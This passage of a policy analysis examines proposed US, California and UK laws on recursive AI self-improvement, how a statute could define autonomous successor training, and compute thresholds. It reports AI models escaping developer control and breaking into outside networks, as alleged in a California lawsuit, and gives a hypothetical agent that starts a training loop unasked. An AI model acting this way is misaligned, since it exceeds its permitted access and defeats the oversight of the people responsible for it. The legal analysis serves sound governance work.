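A model can also become easier to modify after its release. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model in 2027 that nobody knows how to bring up to the forbidden level, and in 2028 someone publishes an easy way to do it. The model can now "easily be modified", although the developer has done nothing since the release and can't recall the copies. A fair statute would presumably judge the developer by what was foreseeable at release, but the summary has no such rule. This uncertainty would affect open-weight developers most, because a company that keeps its weights private can control who modifies them.

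The penalties are by far the harshest reported for any of the five bills. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it. An individual would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is a fine of $1 million per violation.

These penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill, so a capability ban could cover training loops. Someone who ran a loop to create a superintelligence could be guilty even if the loop failed. In American criminal law an attempt normally requires intent, so a researcher who ran the same loop to get a better translation model would probably not be guilty, even though the two researchers' logs might look identical for months.

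The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This pause would stop far more than autonomous training, since it would also apply to engineers who made every decision themselves. The summary doesn't define "advanced", so the pause might cover only the frontier or a good deal of ordinary AI research as well. The ban on superintelligence, unlike the pause, is permanent.

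Both federal bills would be hard to enforce against a laboratory in Beijing. They would instead have the government pursue international agreements and use export controls to keep other countries from building the most dangerous systems.

In the United Kingdom, MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Its title refers to a capability, as the Sanders and Casar title does, but creates no duties. A bill with this name could ban superintelligence, require a licence for work that might lead to it, or only require the government to prepare for it.

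### What each kind of ban misses

Suppose the two-person laboratory uses its loop to make a small model better at writing spreadsheet formulas. A process ban that covers everyone forbids this, but a capability ban allows it because the model remains far below human level at nearly everything else.

Suppose a large company's researchers design every training run and check every result themselves, and the resulting model outperforms human experts in all fields. A capability ban forbids this project, but a process ban allows it, even though it is the only one of the two projects that matters to someone who fears what very capable systems might do.

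However, a process ban can take effect earlier than a capability ban. An operator knows before starting a loop that nobody will review its training runs, so it can know in advance that the loop is illegal. Capabilities are harder to predict, and a company may train a model in good faith and learn only from later tests that it exceeds the limit. The Sanders and Casar bill seems to anticipate this, since the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. But destruction would happen only after the ban had been broken, and it works only if nobody has copied the weights.

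Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capability triggers discourage developers from testing. This objection is stronger when a bad test result could end the company. The agency's power to monitor frontier systems at every stage would reduce the problem at the large companies it monitors, but would do little at a laboratory it does not know about.

People who want to limit the process mostly fear that capabilities will grow too fast for tests and safeguards to keep up. State Senator Josh Becker, who sponsors the California bill on pace, describes the concern in The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) as "explosive growth in capabilities that would blow through our ability to control it". On this view a capability ban comes too late, because a fast loop could pass the forbidden level between evaluations. A process ban acts earlier, but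 it also stops many harmless loops unless it exempts small models or requires a licence only above a certain size. It also needs a workable definition of the process, which the Sanders and Casar ban does not.

### A limit on the pace

Becker's own bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Senate Bill 27), would slow self-improvement at the largest companies but not ban it. Becker introduced it on December 7. Its sponsors are California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project.

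According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that companies could use for recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, would review both limits every quarter. Mowshowitz adds that companies would have to spend a minimum amount on safety and security, and that the bill could lead to limits on how fast capabilities may advance and even absolute limits on how far. Companies would also publish monthly reports on their use of computing power.

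A cap on the share of chips a company may use for self-improvement allows more chips as the company's total grows. Suppose a company has a million chips and the cap is 10%, so it may use 100,000 for self-improvement. If it has 2.5 million chips a year later, the same cap allows 250,000. To hold the company at 100,000, the state would have to lower the cap by about a fifth every quarter, from 10% to roughly 8%, 6.3%, 5% and finally 4%. Quarterly reviews make this possible, but even then, better methods could produce more progress per chip.

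The effect of the cap also depends on whether it is a percentage of all a company's chips or only of those used for research. Suppose two companies each use 100,000 chips for research, and one uses another 900,000 to serve customers. If a 10% cap applies to all chips, the company with customers may use all 100,000 of its research chips for self-improvement, while the other may use only 10,000. If the cap applies only to research chips, both may use 10,000. Mowshowitz reports that the commentator known as Roon likes some of the bill's other provisions but is worried about its use of fractional compute caps.

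The waiting period, by contrast, would matter more as research gets faster. Suppose a company needs three months to develop each new model and then has to wait one month before that model can help train the next. The wait reduces its output from four generations a year to three. If AI shortens development to one month, the wait reduces it from twelve generations a year to six. Even if development took no time, the company could produce only twelve. A company can soften this by continuing to work with its older model during the wait and by trying to make each generation a bigger step. Still, unlike a cap on a share, a fixed delay limits how fast the loop can run.

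Reports differ on when the cap and the waiting period would take effect. The San Francisco Focal's December 7 report describes them as rules that the bill itself would impose on companies. Its report the next day describes them as powers that the Office of Emergency Services could use once AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which summarises Becker's announcement, mentions both a cap and a set of further powers. The office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before using those powers. The bill may therefore combine a standing cap with stricter limits for emergencies.

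All accounts agree that the bill would cover only large developers. Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories "moving fastest", without naming them, according to The San Francisco Focal. Data Governance Signal describes those who must report as "large frontier AI developers", which resembles the term in SB 53. If the law covers whichever five laboratories are fastest, a company that slows down because of the cap could drop off the list while a rival takes its place. If it uses a size test that five companies happen to pass today, the list can grow. A size test is more likely, since a company can't easily tell whether it is the fifth fastest or the sixth.

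Either way, the two-person laboratory could run its loop around the clock. So could a well-funded company just outside the group, which might put all of its chips into self-improvement while its larger rivals stayed under a cap. This would help it to catch up, and the law would then presumably cover it too. Mowshowitz expects critics to say that rules for frontier laboratories alone favour those laboratories, and replies that they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. The reply is convincing for this bill because its limit on speed would slow only the leaders, whereas a reporting duty that burdens everyone can favour large companies.

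Becker and Bonta have a reason to focus on the leading AI companies. In November 2026 Bonta's office sued OpenAI, one of the largest, alleging that experimental models had escaped the company's control during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. Bonta supports Becker's bill as a way to address the problems behind the lawsuit.

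The bill has a section on penalties, but the news reports about it give no amounts. It is at the start of the legislative process, and the session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

Another California bill from the same day, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would amend SB 53. By Mowshowitz's account, it would lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, place outside evaluators inside companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The last change would fill a large gap in SB 53. A company would have to address self-improvement in its published framework even if its self-improvement loop only sped up research, though AB 1 would still not forbid the loop.

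### What happens if the regulator does nothing

Under Khanna's bill, self-improvement is illegal until an agency approves it, so the ban would continue if Congress created the agency but never funded it properly. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would also continue, because it ends only when the agency is running and has its rules in place. The companies would have a strong interest in helping the agency open quickly. They would also have an interest in who runs it, because a friendly agency could approve every application in its first month.

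Under Becker's emergency powers, by contrast, companies continue as before, apart from any standing cap, unless the Office of Emergency Services makes findings. The state would have to show that AI was advancing dangerously fast, using information largely from the companies, and would probably have to defend its findings in court. This burden protects companies against arbitrary limits, but it also means the loops would keep running if the office were slow or understaffed, unlike under Khanna's bill, where a slow agency would leave them switched off.

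Becker's bill, which has the narrowest scope, seems the most likely to pass. Becker has the Attorney General's support, and California's outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, and governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new AI rules, though not necessarily for this bill. In Congress, the two parties have not agreed even on milder legislation, and Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for a federal law. If only Becker's bill passed, newspapers might well report that California had restricted self-improving AI, but the restrictions would apply to only a handful of companies.

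The table sets out the five bills as they stood in early December 2026, with Khanna's as reported in September.

| Bill | Who must obey | What it limits | What ends or changes the limit | Reported penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Unclear: everyone, or mainly four named companies | Process: recursive self-improvement, and models that change their own objectives or controls | Federal guardrails and an agency's approval | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system | Announced in September |
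| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Any person or entity | Capability: superintelligence, or a system that someone can easily modify into it. Also a pause on advanced AI development | Nothing ends the ban. The pause ends once an agency has rules and a review process | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in September |
| Temporary moratorium (McNerney), apparently SB 11 | Unclear: possibly frontier developers only | Process: development of self-improvement technology | Temporary, end point not reported | Not reported | Introduced December 7 |
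| Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27 (Becker) | The largest developers, about five | Pace: share of compute for self-improvement, and delay before a new model helps train others | Quarterly review by the Office of Emergency Services | Amounts not reported | Introduced December 7 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (Sobel, UK) | Not clear from the title | Title refers to a capability | Not clear from the title | Not clear from the title | Introduced |

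## Can a law define autonomous successor training precisely enough to forbid it?

A legislature can describe the clearest cases of autonomous successor training well enough to forbid them. It is much harder to write a ban that leaves out routine work and isn't easy to evade. The main difficulty is defining the human decision that would make a training loop lawful, because a person can approve a training run without understanding it.

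A simple ban might read, "No person shall operate a process in which an AI system trains and evaluates successor models, unless a human being approves each training run." A prosecutor would have to prove every element of this offence, including that the process trained a model, that the model was a successor, and that no human approved the run. The ban does not specify whether the successor must be more capable than the model that trained it, or what the operator must have known.

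### What counts as training

The simplest test is whether the process changes a model's parameters. This usually gives a clear answer, but it covers some changes that nobody fears. For example, developers often round a finished model's parameters so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which alters nearly every parameter and usually makes the model slightly worse. A drafter could exclude rounding by requiring that the process adjust the parameters in response to data or a score.

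The test also covers updates that a model makes while it is in use. In test-time training, the software adjusts the parameters to suit one user's question or session. A popular service could do this thousands of times an hour, too often for anyone to approve each update. These updates usually last only for the session, so the law could exempt most of them by covering only changes that persist.

More seriously, the test leaves out changes to the harness, the software around the model. Chen and colleagues describe an agent editing its own harness as the most concrete form of self-rewriting. But a law that covered harness changes would also cover a programmer whose coding assistant updates its own instruction file.

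### What counts as a successor

A law could define a successor as a model whose parameters derive from those of the model that helped make it. This definition would cover every fine-tuned copy. But an operator could avoid the law by having the AI system train a new model from scratch, which is probably also how a much better design would arise.

Defining a successor as any model that an AI system helped to make would close this gap, but it would also cover almost every other model. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that recursive improvement could take many forms, including AI systems that select or write the training data for the next generation. They think this is plausibly already happening.

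A definition by role works better. A new model would count as a successor when it takes over part of the work of deciding how to train further models or which ones to keep. This singles out the handover that makes a loop recursive. A spam filter trained by a language model would not be a successor, but an improved research model that replaces its predecessor would be. But an operator could leave the original model in charge for a thousand cycles and hand over to the best candidate only at the end. The law would not forbid anything until the handover, and by then the candidate might be far stronger than the original.

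### How much human decision is enough

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that an AI system should need a person's explicit approval and help before it copies or improves itself. As a legal test, approval has the advantage of leaving a record, but it is very easy to give. If a loop launches 80 training runs a day and its owner spends ten seconds on each before clicking "approve", the owner can satisfy the test in about 13 minutes a day.

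*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approval without comprehension is meaningless. It cites Anthropic's definition of work that AI "leads", in which a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" but doesn't have to understand them. The 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August could therefore satisfy an approval requirement without any change in how the company works.

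Bodkin and colleagues also found signs that people can keep approving work while paying less attention to it. They analysed code changes in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. For these changes, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their earlier rate over the same period, and for changes with detected AI use they fell to 36% of that rate. Fewer comments do not prove that reviewers understood less, since the code may have improved or become longer. Still, regulators enforcing a law that required only a formal review would have seen almost no change.

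The drafters could instead require *meaningful* approval and define it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Control is easier to test than understanding. They propose that companies keep permission lists, which record what AI systems may do with and without human approval. A regulator could read such a list to see whether a model may launch a training run or promote a new model by itself. But a company's practice may differ from its list, and a two-person laboratory may have no list at all.

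Understanding is harder to test, and the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose is the most developed attempt. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to a company's training method, and studies it without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them at short notice to a meeting, perhaps ninety minutes long, where they have to explain what the change does, why they made it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

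The audit requires a thorough understanding of the design, software and process, and good familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, because the field lacks that knowledge. The group passes if every important question can be answered by at least one member. The audit tests whether they understood the work when they approved it, so last-minute study should not help. After a failure, the company must pause development and releases that depend on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding.

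Auditors need only a sample. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, *n* random audits find at least one failure with this probability:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance.

No company has tried these audits yet, and they would suit a licensing scheme better than a criminal ban. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person who approved a run months earlier did not understand it, while an audit requires the team to demonstrate its understanding. The audits also require expert auditors with months of access to a company. Bodkin and colleagues designed them for frontier laboratories and say the audits do not address self-improvement with open-weight models.

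Any serious test of understanding would also greatly slow a loop. If a loop completes 80 runs a day and a person needs half an hour to understand each one, approving a day's runs would take 40 hours, or a full working week. Someone who wants to stop fast loops may welcome the delay. A drafter who wants to allow supervised loops could require approval only when a new model replaces an old one.

### Whether the successor must be more capable

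If the offence requires an improvement, the operator can't know whether a loop is illegal until it has succeeded. The court also has to measure the improvement. Suppose a model solves 60% of 500 test exercises and its successor solves 62%. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the gain could easily be luck. A loop that keeps every candidate with a higher score will keep some that are no better than their predecessors.

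People most fear improvement that speeds up further improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Each advance gives AI researchers more capacity but also makes the next advance harder to find. After full automation, progress would accelerate if *r* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. A law could hardly use *r* as an element of an offence, though, because economists estimate it for a whole field from years of data, and an operator couldn't calculate it from the logs of one loop.

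The alternative is to forbid the process whether or not it works, as the law forbids drunk driving whether or not the driver crashes. That gives clearer notice, but it also covers a laboratory that wants a better model for spreadsheet formulas. The drafters could limit the offence to loops intended to make models better at AI research. This would exempt the spreadsheet loop, but it would be unclear whether the offence covered a loop that trains a model to write better programs, since much of AI research is writing programs.

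### What the operator must know or intend

Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to improve a customer-service model by Monday and goes home. Over the weekend, without being told to, the agent sets up a training loop and runs it for thirty cycles. If the offence requires intent, the engineer is innocent. If it requires knowledge, the engineer is probably innocent too, unless they knew the agent would do this. If recklessness is enough, the engineer is guilty only if they recognised a substantial risk of it and went ahead anyway. As agents do this more often, engineers will find it harder to claim they saw no risk.

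A knowledge requirement protects people from conviction for an honest mistake, but it may also reward those who avoid reading their logs. American courts partly deal with this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The statute should also specify which facts the operator must know. It seems fair to require knowledge that the process was training models and that nobody was reviewing the results. If the operator also had to know that the new model was more capable, anyone who skipped the evaluation would have a defence.

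### Five ordinary practices

Here are three ways to combine these choices into an offence.

- Broad: "No person shall use an AI system to train or improve an AI model, unless a human being reviews each change."
- Narrow: "No person shall allow an AI model to design, train and evaluate a more capable replacement for itself without human approval."
- Middle: "No person shall knowingly operate a process in which an AI model chooses how to train new models and which of them to keep, and in which a model trained this way takes over either task, unless a person who can explain the changes has approved the takeover."

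The middle draft does not mention who launches the training, because that is the easiest step to give back to a person. The table applies the drafts to five practices, none of which includes human review of individual changes.

| Practice | Broad | Narrow | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hyperparameter search | Forbids it, if the search program counts as AI | Allows it | Allows it |
| Training on a model's own filtered outputs | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it |
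| Reinforcement learning graded by another model | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it |
| An agent that writes and launches fine-tuning jobs | Forbids it | Allows it, unless the result replaces the agent's model | Allows it, unless the result takes over the agent's role |
| A closed loop over several generations | Forbids it | Forbids it, unless someone clicks "approve" or the models do not improve | Forbids it |

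Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step may change the parameters. A search program might try 200 combinations overnight and keep the one that produces the best model. Developers have automated this for years, so a law might exempt it as routine. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected automated AI research to be essentially a "humongous search" of this kind, covering every decision that affects a model. If that is right, automated research differs from routine tuning in how much the program is allowed to change, and an exemption for "hyperparameter search" might cover both.

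Training on filtered outputs looks more like self-improvement. In STaR, a well-known example, a model writes out solutions to problems, a program keeps those that reach the right answer, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. The improved model then writes the next batch. In a sense each model trains its successor, but a person wrote the procedure and the model can't alter it. More than a quarter of the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed concern training in which a model supplies its own data, rewards or teaching signals, so the broad draft would outlaw a large field of published research.

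Reinforcement learning with a model as the grader raises the same problem at greater speed. The grader scores the answers of the model being trained, and a single run may adjust that model thousands of times. A person could sensibly approve the run, but not each adjustment.

The fine-tuning agent is the closest to the line. Suppose a company asks it to train a small model to sort customer complaints. The agent writes the settings, starts the job, fixes a crash and tries again until the model is accurate enough. The middle draft allows this because the small model never trains anything, even though the agent makes nearly all the decisions. If the company instead asks for a better version of the agent's own model and installs the result automatically, the middle draft forbids the same steps.

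Only the middle draft both separates the closed loop from the other four practices and is hard to satisfy with a nominal approval. It does so through the phrase "a person who can explain the changes", which is the hardest part to prove. It also does not cover agents that improve only their harness, or operators who postpone the takeover.

### Bounded and open-ended loops

A law could use Chen and colleagues' distinction between bounded and open-ended improvement instead of the takeover test. It would permit a loop that improves a model against a fixed, external evaluator, and forbid one that can also change the evaluator or the improvement process. Engineers can check this fairly easily by looking at whether the model has permission to alter the files that contain the tests. Most published research would remain legal, since nearly all of it concerns bounded improvement.

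But a bounded loop can still be dangerous. An operator could fix a large set of difficult AI research tasks as the evaluator and let the loop run until the model surpasses the best human researchers. Conversely, many harmless systems change their evaluator by automatically adding new test questions when models have mastered the old ones.

The survey also shows how hard cases are to classify. One person sorted the papers, mostly with automatic rules, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that every category has borderline papers. Because their scheme classifies methods, a system that improves its answers in March, its evaluator in June and its research methods in September appears in three categories, with no record that these are steps in one continuing process. A statute would need to cover the whole process.

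### Doubts about red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether governments should set red lines for it, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed.

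A forecasting researcher raised the objection that matters most for drafting: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that motivates it. A benchmark score is concrete, but a model can reach it without being dangerous. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. The three drafts above have the same problem. The broad one covers the danger and much else, and anyone can comply with the narrow one with a click.

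Other participants worried that a red line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. One researcher at a frontier company expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Another, who had left such a company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Their crudeness is an advantage because it makes them hard to argue with.

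These interviews are better evidence of the reasons for doubt than of how common that doubt is, because Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited. The interviews also predate most of the automation that Anthropic reported in 2026. Many of the objections concern capability thresholds, which a ban on a process doesn't need.

Almost all the participants favoured transparency measures, and five clearly preferred them to fixed limits. A reporting duty can use a looser definition, because a company that misjudges a doubtful case files an unnecessary report instead of committing a crime. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics that companies could report, including how researchers spend their time, how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems try to subvert research. Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric tracks automation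 perfectly, and Bodkin and colleagues add that such metrics do not show what level of automation is too much. The metrics can therefore inform a regulator, but they do not set the threshold that a criminal offence would need.

One bill in Congress, the bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, takes this approach. It would let federal evaluators ask developers for estimates of the work AI completes without human review, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Evaluators could also ask how developers made the estimates. A few years of such figures would give Congress a much better idea of what a ban would cover.

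### The vagueness objection

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article, raises related complaints about the Sanders and Casar bill. The bill's full text goes further than the sponsors' one-page summary. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, the first being the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

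Reason notes that the sponsors have described today's models as able to automate AI research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models already in use. This objection is mainly about breadth, since a law that plainly bans every leading model is severe but clear. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is vaguer, and two prosecutors could reasonably disagree about whether it covers the rough doubling in the pace of improvement that METR estimated at Anthropic. The bill also defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a court would have to predict how the technology will develop.

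Two Supreme Court decisions suggest how to draft an offence that is less open to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges estimate the risk of an imagined, typical version of a crime. It added that standards such as "substantial risk" are generally acceptable when judges apply them to what someone actually did. A ban on operating a described process is therefore easier to defend than a ban on traits that might lead to superintelligence. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court accepted more vagueness in rules for businesses and in rules with civil penalties. It also said that a knowledge requirement, or the chance to ask the authorities what a rule means, can reduce the problem.

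Congress may need such a draft soon. In November 2026, Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. That bill could not rely on the list of precursors in the same way.

Supporters of a ban can answer the vagueness objection by proposing regulator guidance, safe harbours and advance rulings. Guidance is the simplest of these. A regulator could publish worked examples like the five practices above and revise them every few months, which would also address the complaint that fixed definitions become outdated. But American courts need not follow informal guidance, so a researcher who relies on it takes some risk. The statute can reduce that risk by letting the regulator define terms through binding regulations.

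A safe harbour exempts conduct within stated limits from a law. Suppose it covers any loop that uses less than 10²³ FLOP in a year. The two-person laboratory's thousand-cycle loop uses 4.2 × 10²² FLOP for training, which is within the limit. If the limit also counts the compute the model uses to write practice text, the total rises to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP and the loop no longer qualifies. A safe harbour therefore needs careful definitions too. It also doesn't help larger operators, who still have to work out what the offence means.

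The drafters could offer a procedural safe harbour to larger operators, for example by protecting those that have a named person write a short explanation before each new model takes over. But a safe harbour is useful only if operators can easily tell that they qualify, and a requirement that is easy to check can often be met without real thought, in this case by having an AI system write the explanation in a few seconds.

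Advance rulings give an answer about a particular plan. American foreign bribery law has a procedure of this kind. A company can describe a planned transaction to the Justice Department, which must reply within 30 days, and a favourable opinion creates a presumption that the conduct is lawful. Companies have obtained fewer than a hundred opinions in more than four decades, which suggests that many prefer not to describe doubtful plans to a prosecutor. A researcher may also change a training loop several times in 30 days, so the ruling would have to approve the overall arrangement, including who reviews new models and what the system may alter, and leave the operator free to change the rest.

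Rulings would also give the regulator considerable power. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that poorly designed controls could let a government slow AI research at every company except a favoured one. A regulator could do this without refusing any applications, by answering one company in a week and its rival in six months. A fixed deadline would help prevent that, and so would publishing the rulings, with company names removed, for others to rely on.

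## How would each kind of rule treat a researcher who fine-tunes a foreign open-weight model?

Suppose a researcher at an American university downloads a Chinese open-weight model and sets an agent to improve it through 20 cycles of fine-tuning. The developer-based laws would impose no duties on the researcher, and probably would not even if the original model had taken far more compute to train. An activity-based rule could allow the project or make it an offence, depending on what the researcher does between cycles. The company that made the model, by contrast, has duties only under the developer-based laws.

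### The model and the loop

A suitable model is Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated), it has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Compute depends on the parameters in use, so the estimate is:

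original training ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The true total may be about twice as high, because Moonshot started K2.5 from the weights of an earlier model, K2. The difference doesn't affect any of the results below.

The choice of parameter count in the formula matters much more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a version that uses a model's total parameters, but only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Applying it to K2.5's full trillion parameters would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about thirty times too high and would wrongly put the model in the EU's systemic-risk class.

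In each cycle of the researcher's loop, the model writes 500 million tokens of practice text. The agent keeps the best of it, adds public data to make up a billion training tokens, and trains a candidate. The agent itself runs on K2.5 at first, and then on the best candidate so far. Over 20 cycles, the compute is:

training ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

writing practice text ≈ 2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

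total ≈ 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 0.16% of the compute for the original training. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the loop takes about 3,100 chip-hours and costs about $6,200. The actual cost would be higher, since chips run less efficiently when generating text. A trillion parameters don't fit on one chip, so the researcher would have to rent dozens at once. With 48 chips, the loop would take about 65 hours, or a little over three hours per cycle.

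### California and New York

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a model's total training compute includes the original training run as well as later changes, such as fine-tuning, that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The improved K2.5 therefore starts at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the researcher's loop adds almost nothing. The total is less than 3% of the 10²⁶ threshold, and the researcher would need more than 400,000 further cycles to reach the threshold. Neither the researcher nor Moonshot has trained a frontier model, so SB 53 imposes no duties on either of them.

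An earlier version of the bill also covered some models below the compute threshold. The sponsors removed those models to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same wording as SB 53 to count compute, so it gives the same result. The version the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House* (2026).

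That clause would not have covered the researcher's loop either, because K2.5 is too small, the successor is the same size as its teacher, and the $6,200 spent is far below the $5 million threshold. The clause would have applied to a company that spent $6 million distilling a very large open-weight model, but the March 2026 amendments removed it.

A Columbia professor could also rely on New York's academic research exemption for a university project of any size, but probably not for the same project at the professor's start-up.

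### The European Union

Under European law, a researcher who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

The threshold is a third of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 9.6 × 10²³. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates the parameters, not the compute used to write practice text. The researcher's 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP is 250 times too small. If a long chain of small modifications counts as one, which the test does not specify, the researcher would need 5,000 cycles to cross the threshold, at a cost of about $1.6 million.

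If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If this were the case for K2.5, the researcher's limit would drop to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 174 cycles. A developer that withholds its compute figures can thus expose its users to regulation sooner, but the guidelines allow rough estimates, so few users should need these fallback limits.

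The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would cover people who modify large models sooner than people who make the same change to small ones. But a training loop is meant to get a large improvement from little compute. If 20 cycles made K2.5 a much better AI researcher, they would have changed its capabilities significantly with 0.16% of its original training compute.

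The one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines do not bind the courts, so the European Commission could treat this researcher as a provider. That seems unlikely, since the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed one third.

The guidelines' counting rules for systemic-risk models are also hard to apply to autonomous loops. A provider need not count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as failed experiments that teach a team what to avoid. In the researcher's loop, the agent reads the logs of failed runs and adjusts its plans, so the exemption arguably doesn't cover those runs. A provider may also leave out purely diagnostic evaluations, but evaluations in a loop determine which candidate is kept. These details make no difference at 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, but they could matter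 to a company whose automated research brings it close to 10²⁵.

The duties apply only to someone who places a model on the EU market, and a researcher who keeps the successor in the laboratory has not done so. The AI Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

Moonshot has duties in the EU. Under the guidelines, a company places a model on the EU market when it uploads the weights to a public repository for download, and it remains the provider even if another company hosts the files. K2.5 was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, so it is presumably a general-purpose model. If its licence counts as free and open-source, Moonshot needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

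Moonshot may have much heavier duties for Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At that size, training on 16 trillion tokens is enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and Moonshot used nearly that many for K2.5. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the open-source exemptions no longer apply, and the provider must meet the requirements for models with systemic risk.

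A foreign maker can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider, even though it did no training.

### If the original had taken more than 10²⁶ operations

K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP through pretraining alone, about ten times as many as K2.5 used. But suppose a later Kimi model takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Moonshot publishes its weights.

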